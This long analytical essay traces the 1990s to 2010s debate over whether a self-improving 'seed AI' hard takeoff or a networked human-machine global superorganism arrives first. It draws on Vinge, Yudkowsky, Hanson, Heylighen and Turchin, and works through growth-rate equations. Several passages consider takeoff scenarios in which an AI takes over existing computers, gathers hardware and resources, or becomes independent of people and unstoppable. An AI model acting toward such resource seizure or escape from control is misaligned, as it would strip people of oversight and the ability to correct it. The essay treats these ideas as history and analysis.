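# Hard Takeoff or Global Superorganism: Which Comes First, and What Would Change the Order

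## What are the two transitions, and who set them against each other?

Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Around 2000, a loose circle of programmers, cyberneticists and futurists expected to live to see it, and they had two pictures of how it would come about. In the first, called hard takeoff, a single computer program learns to rewrite itself and surpasses all of humanity within weeks, or even hours. In the second, people, computers and tools grow together into a worldwide system that thinks at a higher level than any of its members, and any self-rewriting program either doesn't exist or matters little. This system has had many names, of which "superorganism" and "global brain" stuck.

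In a hard takeoff, an AI rises from roughly human-level ability or below to superintelligence within hours or weeks. This depends on recursive self-improvement, a process in which a system's improvements also make it better at producing further improvements. A student who finds a better way to study experiences a weak form of this, because they then learn everything faster, including how to study. The student's gains soon run out because people can't rework their own brains. A seed AI would have roughly that ability, since its makers design it to understand and rewrite itself. If each rewrite makes the next one quicker or larger, a hard takeoff might follow. A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years, which gives society time to respond.

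The usual starting point for the global brain is Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Free University of Brussels. In Principia Cybernetica's *The Global Brain FAQ*, he describes it as the intelligent network formed by all people, their computers and the links between them. No person, organisation or computer controls it. The superorganism, an organism made of organisms, also includes the rest of humanity's tools, such as buildings, cars and factories, and the global brain is its information-processing part. Heylighen compares the global brain to a market. Nobody decides how much bread a city will eat tomorrow, yet the bread is there because bakers respond to millions of small purchases. Markets also produce booms, busts and pollution that nobody intended, and Heylighen grants that a global brain would have similar side effects.

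This builds on an idea about evolution that the Soviet-American cyberneticist Valentin Turchin worked out in the 1970s, according to Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a recent book chapter. Turchin used the term "metasystem transition" for the joining of many similar systems under a new level of control, as when cells became animals. Heylighen expects the global brain to be another such transition.

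The methods also differ. AI research tries to build an independent mind, while Heylighen wants to improve existing minds, individually and in groups, through intelligence amplification. In a simple example, Goertzel (2007) describes in *On Becoming a Neuron* how he handed over much of his medium-term memory about work to task lists, and felt more a part of the global brain as a result.

Heylighen remarks that a machine able to create a more intelligent machine is similar to a global brain that has become intelligent enough to improve its own thinking. Both transitions involve feedback, but in a hard takeoff it runs inside one program, while in a global superorganism it runs through billions of people and their machines. This difference affects how fast the transition can go and who is still in charge afterwards.

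### Vinge's list

Both pictures were already in one short essay. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, and "the Singularity" was his name for the point at which such intelligence takes over the work of progress and human forecasts stop being any use. He gave four ways of getting there:

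1. Computers "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. The interface between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The core of the hard takeoff is an argument made in the 1960s by the British mathematician I. J. Good, which Vinge used to explain why the change would be fast. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

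Vinge thought intelligence amplification was very likely an easier road to the Singularity than building a machine mind. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, and building on a working mind ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and software that would treat a working group as a "combination organism". Of the projects he listed, he thought the worldwide Internet was moving fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". His evidence was thin. He pointed to Usenet, the discussion network of the day, where system administrators pooled their knowledge so well that he thought computer systems would collapse without it. Usenet is a good example of people knowing more together than apart, but it doesn't show that a group can have thoughts its best member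 could not have.

Readers tended to remember Vinge's intelligent machine but forget that he also wrote about networks becoming intelligent. In October 1997 a member of the Extropians email list, a forum for people who wanted technology to push back human limits, wrote that he didn't recall Vinge saying anything about the web becoming intelligent. Sullivan (1997), in *Re: Singularity*, replied by quoting the sentence where Vinge had said it.

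A year later Vinge ranked the routes by likelihood, in reply to a discussion of his ideas that the economist Robin Hanson had organised on the Extropians email list (1998). He said betting on such things was really foolish, but put "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because software would grow too complex for anyone to manage. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for the superorganism, which Vinge expected to arrive very gently, if at all.

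So Vinge himself ranked a hard takeoff above the superorganism, though he did not spell out what he meant by his top entry. He had been struck by distributed computer systems that evolve, and in 1993 he had imagined networked devices becoming so common that "our artifacts as a whole" might seem to wake at once. That would be both a network and a hard takeoff. How fast a transition happens is therefore a separate question from whether it happens in one machine or across many. Much of the later argument confused the two, because people assumed that a fast transition meant a single machine and that a distributed one would be slow.

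### The argument on the mailing lists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-described "cognitive engineer", was the most vocal advocate of the machine route. When another list member pointed out that the Singularity in one of Vinge's novels seemed to come from a group mind, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, answered that the idea suited fiction but was a poor forecast. He argued that enhancing people is a two-stage cycle, because technology has to improve people before they can improve the technology, while an AI that improves itself needs only one stage. The surgical methods he had looked at would also take years and work best if begun in infancy. On the same list he wrote that, given computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an intelligence with transhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that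 the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. Asked in effect why anyone should believe this, he answered that he personally thought he could do it, which gives an outsider nothing to check.

The most direct clash came in September 2000, over Marc Stiegler's novel *Earthweb*, which imagines people pooling their judgement through betting markets on a worldwide network. Alex Bokov, a list member, thought something like it might be all that humanity needed. In *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Bokov (2000) conceded that an AI of the kind Yudkowsky envisioned could do everything an Earthweb could and more. But he claimed that the network would be easier to build, would be friendly to human goals by definition, and might be enough to prevent a technological disaster.

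Yudkowsky had two replies, one about ability and one about action. On ability, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, accepted that the network could make thousands of flashes of genius build on one another, in sequences no individual had ever managed. But each flash would still be limited to what a single human mind could hold, so he called the ideal Earthweb "a transhuman but not a superintelligence". On action, he argued that a superintelligence could invent new technologies and use them under one set of motives, whereas a public, distributed network might have an excellent plan and no way to ensure that anyone followed it. He suspected that an Earthweb, once it got going, would conclude that somebody should build an AI.

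Two days later, in a reply under the same heading, Yudkowsky (2000) was blunter. He wrote that the network was no friendlier than it was smart, and that its early versions would amount to six billion people shouting their prejudices. He allowed that it might be useful on the way to superintelligence, but said it could never be more than a "way-station".

The best answer came from Samantha Atkins, another list member, who asked in a later reply why an Earthweb should use only humans as its intelligent parts (Atkins, 2000). It could also include non-human agents and logic processors, and leave some decisions entirely to them. This addresses the argument about ability directly, because the limit of a single human mind applies only while humans do all the thinking. Atkins's idea resembles today's AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and often working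 with other agents. But the more of the thinking the machines do, the harder it becomes to explain why the result is a superorganism rather than an AI with many human helpers. Atkins also objected to Yudkowsky calling superintelligence "solid" when all he had to show was a lot of theory and good intentions.

### San Jose and Brussels, summer 2001

Within a year, the Extropy Institute, the organisation behind the list, held a panel on a version of the question at its fifth conference, EXTRO-5, in San Jose from 15 to 17 June 2001. The panel was titled "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence". More (2001), in *EXTRO-5*, had explained the idea in a call for suggestions that March: "Can we keep up with AIs by integrating with technology?" Human and machine intelligence converge if people can keep up, and the machines develop separately if they can't. This differs slightly from asking which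 transition comes first, because it assumes there will be AIs and asks what happens to the humans. But divergence is very nearly the hard takeoff, and convergence leaves room for the superorganism.

Max More, the institute's president, had floated more than a dozen names for the panel, among them Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Of these only Anders Sandberg was on it in the end, beside Peter Voss, Stiegler and More himself, according to the conference record in the Extropy Institute's *Support our future*. (The same record also lists the panel, with the same four people, under the 1999 conference; since More was still looking for speakers in March 2001, the later date seems safe.)

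Voss was closest to the hard takeoff view. In his discussion notes for Foresight's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), he assumed that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 30 years and redesign itself better than people could. Sandberg came to the question from intelligence amplification, and had spoken at the 1997 conference on extending human memory and intelligence. Stiegler's novel *Earthweb* put the extra intelligence in the network. Yudkowsky sat on a different panel, about making superintelligence friendly, and the Singularity Institute was one of the conference's sponsors.

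Sixteen days after EXTRO-5 closed, the first Global Brain workshop opened in Brussels, chaired by Heylighen and limited to thirty people. The organisers hoped to agree on a general definition of the global brain. Their call for papers, the Global Brain Workshop's *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), required contributions to address systems of interacting human and technological components, with intelligence that emerged from many of those components "rather than being localized in one or a few". A seed AI meets neither condition, so the call limited contributions to one of the two rival views that EXTRO-5 had presented together in San Jose.

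### Who belonged where

Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, created in July 2000 to bring about the Singularity, were on the side of the machine. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* argues that AI is easier to develop than intelligence enhancement, the reverse of what Vinge thought in 1993. The plan's target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. In *Re: Posthuman Politics*, Yudkowsky (2001) still put the most likely time at 2008 to 2010, with the odds falling below 5 per cent by 2020. Those years passed without a Singularity. (Vinge had said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended.) Yudkowsky's missed forecast counts more against the timetable and the confidence behind it than against the mechanism, which does not depend on a particular date.

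Yudkowsky has since changed his mind about whether anyone should build superintelligence. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* described him as a former evangelist for superintelligence who now argues that it would kill everyone, when he debated AI again with More, Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More, after an introduction by Voss. This report assigns people to camps by what they expect to happen, whether or not they want it.

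Turchin, Heylighen and the computer scientist Cliff Joslyn were on the side of the network. As Goertzel recounts in the profile *Francis Heylighen*, they founded the Principia Cybernetica project in 1989 to apply cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to modern computer systems. The Global Brain Group followed in 1996 with about ten members. They did not share the other camp's fears. In his FAQ, Heylighen dismisses the idea that machines will replace humanity as groundless from the global brain perspective. He argues that evolution builds on what already works, and that a brain plus something will always be greater than the something alone. The second claim is more a slogan than an argument, because it would fail as soon as the human part slowed the rest down.

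Ben Goertzel belonged to both camps. He founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen, and he was also building an AI at Webmind, a New York company. In his Brussels talk, according to the abstracts kept by the Global Brain Institute, he presented that AI as both the "cortex" of the global brain and a path to the Singularity. Ten years later, introducing an interview with Heylighen, Goertzel described their views as largely overlapping but significantly different. He thought powerful AI systems should deliberately guide the intelligence of the world's networks.

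Others also tried to combine the two. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who had also spoken in Brussels, defended one version on Yudkowsky's list SL4. In *Re: New Singularity-relevant book*, Hibbard (2002) argued that the value of connecting people will drive the development of machines that know billions of people well, while a human being can know only about 200 that well. James Rogers, a list member, objected that such a machine would probably store most people as small departures from an average person, and that its level of consciousness would depend on the machine's limits rather than on how many people it met.

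Three questions run through all of these exchanges. The first is whether each transition is possible. For the superorganism, the answer depends partly on what counts as one, since Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who reckoned it had happened centuries ago. Each transition therefore needs an arrival threshold, a stated test for whether it has happened. The second question is whether either transition depends on the other. Yudkowsky thought the network might help bring about the machine, and Goertzel wanted the machine to complete the network. The third is what decides the order. That depends largely on locality, the degree to which gains in AI ability stay inside one project instead of spreading through the economy. One program can get ahead of everyone else if the gains stay local, but if they spread, everyone's tools improve together and the network has time to grow.

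## How would a self-modifying AI reach superintelligence quickly?

A computer program is text that another program can read and change. Between 1998 and 2002, Yudkowsky built the case for a hard takeoff on this fact, in essays and in mailing-list arguments with people who mostly weren't persuaded. The case has three steps, each harder to defend than the one before: an AI can access its own code, its changes to that code make it better at making further changes, and its progress therefore comes in sudden jumps.

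### A mind that can edit itself

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) observed that people can think about their own thoughts but not about their individual neurons, whereas an AI could inspect any part of itself. Its makers might even give it a sense for code, much as people have a sense of sight. Human programmers lack this sense and must reason slowly about what a program does, so he compared them to blind painters. An AI with such a sense might write better programs than people while still less intelligent than they are in most other ways.

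The AI could also expand onto more hardware. By his figures, the front part of the human brain became about six times larger, relative to other primates, over five million years. When he wrote, computing power was doubling every eighteen months, a rate that gives a sixfold increase in 3.9 years. An AI project might not have to wait that long, because a striking early result might bring in the money to rent hundreds of times more hardware. A chip also carries out billions of sequential steps a second, while a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second.

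As a claim about software, this is hard to dispute. But the seed AI in these texts was a program that people had designed piece by piece, while today's leading AI systems consist mostly of billions of numbers set by training. A system can read its own numbers and still understand little of what they do.

### Gains that produce gains

Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture improves itself weakly, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains doing the work have stayed essentially the same. Evolution likewise built better and better brains without becoming more intelligent itself. In strong self-improvement, the system making the improvements is itself improved. He thought nothing in nature did this, so he distrusted every historical comparison, including those that supported his own view.

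He did not think the process could start from nothing. His list of stages begins with an AI no better than an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. It ends with an AI that makes the same kinds of improvement as its programmers, but less well. He wrote that the field treated the stages after that as taboo: an AI that equals its programmers, then one that outdoes them, and at some point one that keeps improving with no programmers at all. People would do nearly all the work during the early stages. Recursive self-improvement would therefore become possible once people had a good AI, but it would not be an easy way to get one in the first place.

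### Jumps and bottlenecks

The claim about speed is older. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE*, announced a half-finished book-length text called *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and within a day he was defending it against Robin Hanson. He told Hanson that a seed AI's history would be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He argued that if a gain in intelligence makes the AI efficient enough to find the next gain, it improves quickly; otherwise, it stops until people step in. Slow, steady progress would come only from human help or added computing power.

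Hanson reasonably replied that anyone with a list of ideas tries the easy and promising ones first. An improved AI gets through each idea faster, but the remaining ideas are harder and more of them fail, so the two effects oppose each other. In the growth he knew about, big, easy wins were rare and most progress came from many small ones.

Yudkowsky accepted this for any one level of intelligence. He expected each version of the AI to have a burst of ideas and then level off, as had happened with AM and EURISKO, two discovery programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. He thought further progress depended on whether the burst was enough to reach the next level. He compared the AI to a climber on a ladder whose arms grow longer with each rung. A climber who can't reach the next rung on the first few tries will probably hang there until someone gives them a push, but one who can may go all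 the way up. He expected each version either to exhaust its potential within a few hours or to get stuck in a run that would take centuries.

He argued that human science looks smoother because it mixes many kinds of mind. Most researchers are merely competent, and occasionally a genius breaks a deadlock. If all physicists had exactly the same ability, physics would stall until they all became Newtons, leap forward, and then stall again until they all became Einsteins. An AI's progress would be more like this, alternating between stalls and leaps.

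This answers Hanson's objection but doesn't show that he was wrong. The ladder explains why progress would be jerky *if* the rungs are far apart compared with the climber's reach, but not how far apart they are. History didn't settle the question either. Yudkowsky cited the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. In the exchange that Yudkowsky quoted, Hanson replied that such breakthroughs were short only compared with a million years, and that they raised the growth rate without multiplying anything a hundredfold in a few years. By 2002 Yudkowsky conceded that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin, and that there was "no idea how fast progress will occur after this point is reached".

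### Weeks or hours

He had sounded surer a year earlier. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, launched on the day EXTRO-5 opened, was about how to make a superintelligence benevolent, and it included a table of assumptions that different people would call conservative. He explained the difference with a toll bridge. Someone forecasting the revenue should assume that half the expected traffic will turn up, while the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. The main entries, reworded, are these:

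| | Cautious for a forecaster | Cautious for a designer of safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months or years to more-than-human ability | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| Self-improvement | Slow, with human help or real-world trials | Fast and self-directed, perhaps with neither |
| Starting point | Near-human intelligence | Possibly no general intelligence at all |
| Place in the world | The AI has to cooperate with people to survive | The AI has its own nanotechnology and needs nobody |
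| Mistakes | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version must contain no fatal error |

Nanotechnology here means machines that build things molecule by molecule, which many people on these lists expected within a few decades.

The two entries for speed have different endpoints, and more-than-human ability is a much lower bar than superintelligence, so the right-hand column is even more extreme than it looks. Assuming such a fast takeoff would still be reasonable as a design rule, because an AI that stays safe through a takeoff lasting hours will probably stay safe through one lasting years. But Yudkowsky wrote that he pictured an extremely powerful AI produced by an ultrarapid takeoff partly because it was the conservative assumption and partly because he thought it "actually the most likely scenario". The toll bridge doesn't support that second claim, which rests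 entirely on the ladder.

### Voss and Sandberg

Peter Voss reached a similar conclusion on practical grounds, arguing that machines are easier to improve than people. Engineers can open a machine, replace a part and test the result the same day. The brain has no documentation, and experimenting on one requires the person's consent.

Anders Sandberg, who sat with Voss on the EXTRO-5 panel, raised three difficulties. Few researchers were working on general AI. Specialised systems paid better, so money would keep going to them. And a system that learns in a general way, as a child does, would take a long time to train. Voss replied that all this would only delay the event.

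Voss seems right about the shortage of researchers and money, which affects when a takeoff begins but has little bearing on how fast it goes once an AI can do the research itself. That shortage has also ended, so Sandberg's objection on that point no longer applies. But if every new version of an AI has to train for months before anyone can tell whether it is better than the last, each cycle of improvement takes months, however clever the AI is. An AI could avoid this delay by editing its own code directly, or by finding much faster ways to train a successor.

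### The growth equation

Hanson tried to express the argument mathematically in 1998. He proposed treating raw computing power, code efficiency, and intelligence as separate quantities, each growing at a rate that depended on all three. Yudkowsky agreed, and said the curve would be "either flat or sharp" for any reasonable choice of function.

A simpler equation is enough to check that. Let *I* be the AI's ability, and let its rate of growth be

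dI/dt = cI^k

Here *c* sets the overall pace, and *k* measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. When *k* is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast. When *k* is 0.5 it improves only about 1.4 times as fast, and when *k* is 1.5 about 2.8 times as fast. If ability starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 per year, the equation gives these values:

| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
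|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

The formulas behind the columns are (1 + 0.05t)² for *k* = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for *k* = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.05t)² for *k* = 1.5. The last formula goes to infinity at year 20, when its denominator reaches zero. Nothing in the equation slows the growth, but no real ability becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true before then, when the AI runs into some physical limit.

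So "either flat or sharp" was too strong. When *k* is 0.5 or 1, ability keeps rising forever without exploding, and both values give reasonable functions. The dichotomy is much closer to the truth when *k* is above 1.

This is why the dispute is about *k*. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a better AI does better research and that the easy discoveries come first. The exponent reflects the net effect of the two. If problems get harder faster than the AI gets better at solving them, *k* is below 1 and percentage growth slows, whereas *k* is above 1 if the AI improves faster than the problems get harder. Nobody in 1998 could measure *k*, and the table shows why it would have been difficult. After five years the three cases differ by less than 15 per cent, which any rough measure of something as vague as ability could easily miss. Even in the *k* = 1.5 case, growth would look fairly unremarkable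 for the first ten years.

Even a value above 1 does not guarantee a *hard* takeoff, because the time society has to respond also depends on where human ability falls on this scale. In the last column, society has twenty years to respond to everything that happens above human level if human ability is at 1, but about five weeks if it is at 40,000. Doubling the pace *c* halves all these times. Yudkowsky's best reason for expecting a large *c* was the speed of computer chips, but fast chips help less with any step that has to wait for something outside the computer.

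### Does self-improvement run out?

Francis Heylighen later objected that the gains from this feedback can shrink with each round. His example was the supercompiler, a kind of program invented by his colleague Valentin Turchin that rewrites other programs to run faster. Because it is itself a program, it can also rewrite itself. Heylighen supposed that the first pass might make it 2 times faster, the next 1.3 times and the one after that 1.1 times. Together, these illustrative gains would make it 2.86 times faster, and if they keep shrinking in the same way, the total settles at about 3. The supercompiler has then reached a fixed point, where applying it to itself changes nothing.

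This is surely right for a supercompiler, because there is only so much waste to remove from a program that must go on doing the same job. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 1998, when he wrote that running an optimising compiler on itself "doesn't go to infinity". He thought optimisation was useless except where it freed computing power for more intelligence. A seed AI would also change *what* it computes, by inventing new methods of thought. It is harder to say whether that process also has a fixed point. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reviewed the limits that computation puts on such systems and proposed a "convergence theory" of how they would behave in general.

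Heylighen's example also holds the hardware fixed. Suppose instead that the AI uses its gains to get more computers, and that rewriting its code always brings it to 3 times whatever its hardware could do before. If its hardware grows only as the square root of its ability, it reaches a fixed point at 9 instead of 3. If hardware grows as ability to the power 0.8, the fixed point is 243. If hardware grows in proportion to ability, there is no fixed point, because the AI triples its ability every round. These figures are invented, like Heylighen's, but they show that the conclusion depends heavily on how fast hardware grows with ability. Even an AI that eventually reaches a fixed point could improve a great deal first.

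New data has a similar effect. A program that only rearranges what it already knows will eventually run out of things to rearrange, but if it runs experiments, it can learn something that makes another round of self-modification worthwhile.

So the objection shows that self-improvement must stop for a sealed program on a fixed machine, which is how many people imagined the seed AI, but not that it must stop in general. New hardware and data take time to get. An AI can rent existing computers in hours, but once it has rented what is available, someone has to build more factories and power stations. Experiments in the outside world can't be hurried. The AI also depends on other people for both hardware and data, which connects this argument to the objection that a mind needs a body and a world. The more the AI needs new hardware and data to escape its fixed point, the less plausible it is that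 it would reach superintelligence in weeks or hours.

### Deadlines, and a second attempt

Not all of Yudkowsky's early dates were forecasts. *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as a deadline and explicitly denied that it was the most likely date. He feared that nanotechnology would destroy humanity if a friendly AI did not arrive first. The missed deadline suggests that this danger was less urgent than he believed.

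Yudkowsky meant 2008 as a forecast. In January 2001 another list member recalled that he had first said 2035 and then 2025, and asked why the date was now 2008. Yudkowsky did not dispute the earlier dates. He replied that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers, and had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. He also thought nanotechnology was moving much faster than expected. He told the list member that 2025 was so far beyond the expected date that it was safe to rely on, which turned out to be wrong.

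He later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. That includes all the texts in which he first made the seed AI argument, so it is fairest to judge a later version.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the argument as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computers, faster computers or better methods of thought, and these produce more thinking. He called the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treated its size as an open problem.

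To explain what was at stake, Yudkowsky described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. (Yudkowsky, like physicists, wrote this factor as *k*, but it is a different quantity from the exponent in the growth equation.) The reaction dies away if the factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a factor of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out after a delay. With the same factor but no delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

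For an AI there are likewise two things to know: how much each gain yields, and how long it takes to yield it. Yudkowsky described three outcomes:

- In a "fizzle", the factor is below 1. Each further gain needs exponentially more effort, and the process soon dies out.
- In a "combustion", it is slightly above 1. AIs gradually speed up a world economy that is already growing, and people have some chance to react. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
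- In an "explosion", it is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, because the AI can rewrite its software or take over existing computers without waiting for new chip factories.

He still expected the explosion and still thought that a self-improving AI would either get stuck or break through. But he now allowed for a possibly narrow border between the two, where progress was slow and steady. He also no longer insisted on weeks or hours, and said that going from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take "months or years, or days or seconds". This range includes some soft takeoffs, so the 2013 argument predicts less than the 2001 one and is much harder to refute.

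He also dropped one of his own arguments. At seventeen, he used to ask what would happen once computers did the research that doubled their speed every eighteen months. Taken literally, the argument implied that the next doubling would take nine months and the one after that four and a half, so speeds would become infinite after three years. By 2013 he expected this to matter little, since an AI trying to advance quickly would improve its methods or take over existing machines before waiting for new ones.

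His main evidence was human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had from our more ape-like ancestors to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain did not seem to become drastically harder. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly a fifth of the body's energy, so bigger brains must have kept bringing enough benefit to justify the energy they used. He thought better brain designs had made extra size more worthwhile, and that in an AI, better software might likewise make extra hardware more useful, and vice versa. He added that giving a promising AI far more computers might push its factor above 1.

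The weak point in the comparison with chimpanzees is that humans may owe much of their lead to language, which lets millions of people build on each other's work and which a species can gain only once. Yudkowsky took this seriously, but doubted that such a young species had already crossed every threshold of this kind. His doubt is reasonable, but it isn't an estimate of how much crossing the next threshold would add.

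He found something closer to a measurement in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700. A later program called Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power, so better methods alone can improve performance a great deal. But adding computing power to an unchanged chess program improves its play less and less, and human programmers, not the chess programs, found the better methods. Measured returns from AI systems that do AI research would be much better evidence, but nobody had any in 2013.

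## How would networked people and machines become a superorganism?

Supporters of the superorganism idea drew on Valentin Turchin to explain how billions of separate people and machines could start to think and act as one. Turchin thought evolution had already done this several times with simpler parts. The supporters needed a different explanation from the one for a seed AI, which would become more intelligent by rewriting itself, because the superorganism has no central program to rewrite.

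### From cells to animals

Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition*, by Turchin and Cliff Joslyn, describes how copies of any system, perhaps with variations, can join together in a larger system. The larger system also contains a new mechanism that controls what the copies do and how they multiply. It can then multiply and come under higher control in the same way, adding another level each time.

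The classic example is the origin of animals. A free-living cell divided, and its copies stayed together. At first, control only held the cells in place. Later the cells specialised and formed tissues and organs, which hormones and nerves coordinated. The controllers are often modified versions of the things they control. Turchin (1991) noted in *Integration and differentiation* that nerve cells are still basically cells, and called army officers "specialized soldiers".

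Control and variety then reinforce each other. According to Principia Cybernetica, many different parts are of little use until something can coordinate them. A liver cell, for instance, is useful only as part of a body. Once the parts can be coordinated, they multiply and diversify, which makes better control more useful.

The definition of a metasystem transition is broad. An army of conscripts fits it, and so does the early programming language Fortran, because its translator controls the programs that control the machine. A transition can even involve a single copy of the original system, as long as a new level of control appears. Humanity could therefore go through a metasystem transition without becoming anything like an animal.

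### Are people like cells?

The copies already exist, since there are billions of people and they are all fairly similar. Turchin thought the control had begun to appear too. In his account of evolution, associations came to control reflexes, thinking came to control associations, and culture came to control thinking. His 1977 book *The Phenomenon of Science* called science the "super-brain" of humanity. He pointed out that population, production and science were growing at rates in the ratio 1:2:4, and compared this to a healthy organism whose muscles grow faster than its body and whose brain grows faster still. These growth rates are weak evidence that science works as a brain, because almost any new activity outgrows the population for a while, as air travel did.

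The comparison is looser for what is controlled, since an animal's body regulates when its cells divide, while laws and customs only influence how many children people have. A society's boundaries are also hard to define. In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, Heylighen and Campbell (1995) asked whether an employee at home watching television still belongs to the firm. They also discussed the control theorist William Powers, who denied that societies control anything, because a society has no goal or perceptions of its own, only people trying to influence each other. Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell thought this went too far, since laws and markets do constrain people, but they agreed that the constraints often conflict.

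The last step fits humanity worst. Animals have offspring, but there is only one humanity, and it has nothing of its own kind to join. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) avoids this problem by using a different test, which counts a system as living if its parts keep producing one another. Humanity passes because people produce tools and, with the help of tools, more people. But a medieval village would also pass, so we can't use this test to determine whether anything new is happening to humanity.

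### Why would anyone join?

In his FAQ for Principia Cybernetica, Heylighen argued that something like a global brain will probably evolve whether or not anyone wants it. He reasoned that people and groups who take part gain such an advantage that others have to imitate them or fall behind. He thought a few could stay outside, as hermits always have, provided they did no harm.

Heylighen thought rival global brains were unlikely for a similar reason. When progress is exponential, small differences in speed become large gaps, and the slower bloc has to open up to the faster one, as he thought the Cold War had shown. If two blocs start at the same size and one grows by 4 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, the first is 62 per cent larger after fifty years. Supporters of a hard takeoff expect a leading AI project to pull away for much the same reason, but Heylighen expected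 the loser to copy the winner's successes, which is possible only if locality is low.

The argument explains well why people adopt a network. It explains much less convincingly why they would become parts of a superorganism, because a company can use the Internet to beat its competitors without giving up any of its aims. The pressure to imitate also doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. Heylighen and Campbell described trees in a forest that grow taller to escape each other's shade. Any tree that stopped growing would be shaded by the others, yet on average the trees get no more light than before, and they blow over more easily.

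How many people would join also depends on what joining means. In the 1993 Principia Cybernetica note *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin imagined people with their nervous systems connected directly to machines and to each other. They said this integration had to be voluntary and that probably only a small part of humanity would choose it. By contrast, the global brain described in the FAQ as nearly unavoidable is mostly people using a better web.

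Many readers feared they would end up like the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who share one mind and have no individuality. Heylighen answered in the FAQ that a global brain gets its intelligence from the differences between its members. If everyone made the same choices, it would be no smarter than one person. Even an ant colony needs some members to stray from existing trails, or it would starve once the food at the end of them ran out.

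This is a good reason to think a global brain would need diversity, but needing diversity doesn't guarantee that it would preserve it. In a 2011 interview with Goertzel, Heylighen said that culture already limits our freedom without our noticing, and that a global brain could at least record the reasons for its suggestions. Goertzel still worried that the network might offer more freedom to the few who want it while shaping most people not to want it. He also pointed out that companies such as Google kept their reasons secret, and Heylighen agreed that this was a problem.

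### A web that learns

Unlike most people who wrote about the global brain, Heylighen tried to build a piece of it. He and his doctoral student Johan Bollen designed a web that would reorganise itself as people used it. They borrowed the idea from Hebb's rule, according to which a connection between two neurons gets stronger when both are active in close succession.

Bollen and Heylighen used three rules in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (1996). Suppose a reader goes from page A to page B to page C.

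- Frequency adds 1 to each link the reader followed, here A to B and B to C.
- Transitivity adds 0.5 to the shortcut from A to C, because someone who starts at A may really be looking for C.
- Symmetry adds 0.3 to each reverse link, here B to A and C to B.

The middle column below shows the link weights after ten readers take this path, if all the links start at zero. Page A now has a link to C that nobody wrote. If six more readers follow it, C moves above B to the top of A's list.

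| Link | After ten readers go A, B, C | After six more go straight from A to C |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 10 |
| A to C | 5 | 11 |
| B to C | 10 | 10 |
| B to A | 3 | 3 |
| C to B | 3 | 3 |
| C to A | 0 | 1.8 |

An unused link keeps its weight under these rules, but it drops off the list that readers see once enough other links outrank it.

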